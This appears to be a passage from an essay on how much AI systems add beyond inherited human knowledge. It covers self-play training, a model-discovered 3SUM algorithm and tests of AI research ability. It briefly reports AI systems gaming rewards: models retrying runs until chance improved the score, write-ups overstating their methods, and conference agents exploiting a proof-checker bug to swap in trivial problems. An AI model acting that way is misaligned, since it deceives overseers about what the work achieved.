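AlphaGo Zero also inherited the rules, the scoring, the board's symmetries and a method of search from its makers. They gave it no strategy, so it deserves much more credit for its play than Deep Blue does. The trained network is as narrow as Deep Blue, but the learning method is more general.

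In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues applied self-play to language models in *Absolute Zero*. One model invents small programming problems and then tries to solve them. It might have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check each answer, and the model gets a larger reward for inventing problems that it can solve only some of the time. The researchers supplied no problems or solutions for this training, but accuracy on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 percentage points for a general model and by 15.2 for a version that had already been trained further on code.

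The "zero" in the title refers only to the last stage of training. Earlier training on trillions of words had already taught both models the programming language, a good deal of mathematics and what a sensible problem looks like. Their unequal gains suggest that what a model learns in earlier training affects how much it can learn from practice.

Learning from practice can still be measured separately from inherited knowledge by looking at improvement instead of the final score. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports on a test in which models play the same board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially, and they improved almost as much as people did. They surely brought a lot of general knowledge to the first game, but their improvement after it came from their own experience.

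### An algorithm that people had missed

The clearest case of a model going beyond the record is in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026). The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and decades of work had made it only slightly faster. Finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points took about n³ steps. Computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

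Both assumptions are false. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves only about 1% of the steps, so the result matters for theory rather than practice.

The two problems reduce to filling in selected entries of a large table, which is the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Suppose the large table has N rows and N columns, each entry takes 100 multiplications, and we need a tenth of the entries. Computing them one at a time takes about 10N² steps. Fast matrix multiplication fills in the whole table in roughly N² steps, including the nine-tenths we don't need. The new algorithm adapts one such method, which Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and leaves out operations that serve only the unwanted entries. For astronomically large N, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the total to about 0.75N².

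An Anthropic employee had set an internal Claude model to work on open problems in the theory of cryptography. Its task was to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, but it developed this algorithm instead. The session produced 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) without human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and an Anthropic model checked the main theorems with the proof checker Lean.

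Much of the model's material came from earlier work. Coppersmith's method uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage had published in 1981. Other researchers had connected such tables to 3SUM and shortest routes, mostly to show that problems were hard. But people had the same material, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Access to the record was therefore not enough to find the algorithm. Unless most of what mathematicians do also counts as "information retrieval", the term is a poor description of what the model did.

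One success doesn't show how often such a model fails, how many other sessions produced nothing, or how well it would do in another field. It also doesn't show that the model would have made any progress without the work of Schönhage and Coppersmith.

Two papers from November 2026 prove nearly the same theorem but divide the credit between people and AI differently. Both refute the hypothesis that, in networks whose links each join three or more points, no method of finding a fully linked group of a given size is much faster than trying every group. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) reports that researchers proposed an algebraic approach to ChatGPT 6 Pro, which obtained the main result "with a little encouragement". In *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, Fischer (2026) describes his result as almost entirely due to AI. If we scored the models by the theorem alone, we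 would miss that people supplied the approach in the first case and apparently contributed much less in the second.

People also learn from AI systems. Weeks after the 3SUM result, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) presented a different algorithm in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* and extended their approach to larger sets of numbers. Cumulative culture normally works this way, with people building on each other's results, but here one of the contributors was a program.

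### New results and new concepts

Making a new algorithm from known parts is different from forming a new concept like force or gravity. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed that models trained mainly on human work may be unable to go beyond the concepts people already have. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They imagine a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but where the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think such a model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity.

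That seems right, but no person from before Newton could have done so either. People needed more than two centuries, better instruments and many intermediate theories to get from the physics of 1650 to general relativity, so the example doesn't show that machines are worse than people at making such discoveries.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment on whether a model can recognise a new way of seeing old evidence without relying on its memory of the history. The researchers gave an open model with 20 billion parameters three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones. For each episode, the model had to decide which of two candidates reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's relativity did and Lorentz's ether theory did not. With the original names, the model chose correctly 87% of the time. When the researchers replaced every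 name with a meaningless one, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve.

Relativity was the exception, at 100% both times, apparently because its formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. This suggests the model was relying on memory. But accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on the invented episodes, which the model can't have remembered from history books, so meaningful names probably help with reasoning as well as recall. The model is also much weaker than the best models of 2026, so the result is stronger evidence of a problem with tests that use famous discoveries than of a limit on what machines can do.

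### A training method that models did not find

Mathematics may suit machines unusually well because proofs are easy to check. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI in a messier field. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model, giving each 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper.

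Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both write-ups overstated how new and useful the methods were.

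These two models could not match one particular invention with this budget, but that doesn't show that they cannot invent. Epoch chose a published success as the standard, and most human research projects would probably do badly against it too. A fairer human comparison would give several research teams the same task and budget, and no access to the paper.

Models that knew the published method still could not match its result. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So the models struggled partly with carrying out an idea, not only with having one. The apes in Herrmann's study also showed that a record of what others did is less useful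 to a learner who can't put it into practice.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two similar cases. Agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected the research in both cases. Two cases are a small sample, and the graders may have been harder to please because they already had their own answers. But both studies suggest that models are worse at judging whether an uncertain line of research is worth pursuing than at solving problems whose answers they can check.

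### Machines that learn from one another

AI agents can pass on what they know far more completely than people can. A person has to put an idea into words, and the listener has to reconstruct it, but an operator can copy an agent's entire memory or use one agent's experience to train thousands of others. Genewein and colleagues expect that the culture of very advanced systems could therefore change much faster than ours.

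They also describe a 2026 experiment by Davide Paglieri and colleagues that shows social learning among agents. The agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference, where they had to prove harder and harder conjectures. When they began to struggle, one agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats.

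Copying worked here much as it did in Rendell's tournament, because agents adopted a behaviour that was already earning others rewards. Copying raised the group's score without helping anyone prove the theorems. If the automatic checker supplied the reward in Υ, the cheats would outscore the honest agents, but the fault would be in the environment as a test rather than in the formula.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to use. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon filled with posts and philosophical papers. But *Autoreflection* (2026) warns that one such paper could be the work of an agent, several copies of it or people pretending to be agents. Texts that people may have written are weak evidence about machine culture.

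### The argument that advanced intelligence is social

James Evans, a sociologist who co-wrote the 2025 article on cultural technologies, has since taken its ideas in a different direction. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) agree that language models contain human social intelligence in a new form, but they also expect the models to become members of societies alongside people. They reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone else.

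Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law let institutions plan beyond one lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy, and Evans and colleagues say the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". The wheel experiments support part of this argument, since they show that a chain of people can improve a technology that none of them fully understands. However, this doesn't mean that individual brains contributed little, since chimpanzees also live in groups but haven't developed accounting.

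Evans and colleagues draw on their earlier study of two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On hard problems, this reasoning reads as if several people with different views were questioning and correcting one another. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models became more accurate. The pattern also grew stronger when training rewarded models only for correct answers.

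This is good evidence that considering several points of view helps a model reason, but weaker evidence that intelligence has to be social. A single network writes all the voices, and it learned from text full of human arguments, so debate may just be the best method of checking available to it. AlphaGo Zero checks its moves by searching ahead, without debate.

Evans and colleagues also expect agents to divide hard problems among copies of themselves, which could divide their parts further. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They observe that today's groups of agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation, and they consider it an open question whether many copies of one model can achieve more together than separately.

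### Whether a population can be scored as one agent

Chollet accused believers in an intelligence explosion of thinking about individual agents. Yudkowsky answered that it "matters little" whether a computing system is a hundred agents or one, as long as it behaves in a coherent, goal-directed way when seen from outside. The definitions allow this, because if a hundred agents pool their observations, choose a joint action and receive one reward, their combined rule for acting is a policy, and Υ applies to it.

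But coherence is a hard condition to meet. Suppose three agents vote on outcomes X, Y and Z. From best to worst, the first ranks them XYZ, the second YZX and the third ZXY. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The group has no best outcome and no consistent ranking, so its optimisation power is undefined, even though each member's is well defined. The agents at the mathematics conference had a similar problem once some were cheating and others were boycotting.

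When a group does share a goal, its score depends heavily on whether the resources it uses are counted. A single blind guess averages about 1.4 bits of optimisation power. If 1,024 agents each make one guess and the group keeps the best, it averages about 10.8 bits but uses 1,024 times the resources. By Yudkowsky's quotient, the group is far less intelligent than one of its members. A well-organised group could do much better by sharing what it learns.

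Scoring the whole group also changes how an inherited method counts. In the earlier example, an agent gained 8 bits with 2 units of effort by using a method that took others 100 units to discover. If 50 agents use it on separate tasks, they gain 400 bits in total with 100 units of effort. Adding the effort of discovery gives 400 bits for 200 units, or 2 bits per unit. The inventors and users now belong to the same agent, so no agent gets credit for another agent's work.

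But this only works if the group includes everyone who contributed, which for a language model means the people who wrote its training text as well as its engineers. The resulting score would describe a large part of civilisation, so we could not use it to judge whether GPT-6 Astra is more intelligent than Fable 5.2 or a person.

### Separating what a system inherits from what it adds

To find out what a learner adds to the knowledge it is given, researchers have to give different learners the same knowledge. They can now attempt this with models trained only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. A researcher could ask it for a later discovery. Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general procedure can decide every question in formal logic would be a good target because it required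 no laboratory.

A modern model told to forget everything after 1930 still gives answers influenced by later knowledge. Modern AI tools for reading scanned pages can also insert present-day facts into old text, so Talkie's makers avoided them. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If the model can answer questions about events after 1913, later knowledge has leaked in. A modern model helped choose the events and favoured the ones it knew, which limits the check.

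A clean model would allow two comparisons. Training a second learning method on the same old text would show which method makes better use of it. Training the first method on modern text, with the target and everything that depends on it removed, would show how much the additional knowledge helps. People should also take the test, with the same books and a fixed amount of time, although no one can remove the modern knowledge they already have.

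These comparisons would show which learner does better with a given inheritance, though the ranking might change with a larger inheritance. Even they would not divide a system's ability into inherited and individual shares, for the same reason that one can't divide human achievement between brains and culture.

Silver's team trained one Go network to imitate the moves in a large collection of expert human games, and another of the same design only by self-play. The imitation-trained network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day. Nobody has yet run the same comparison for general reasoning, where practice is slower and there is often no clear winner.
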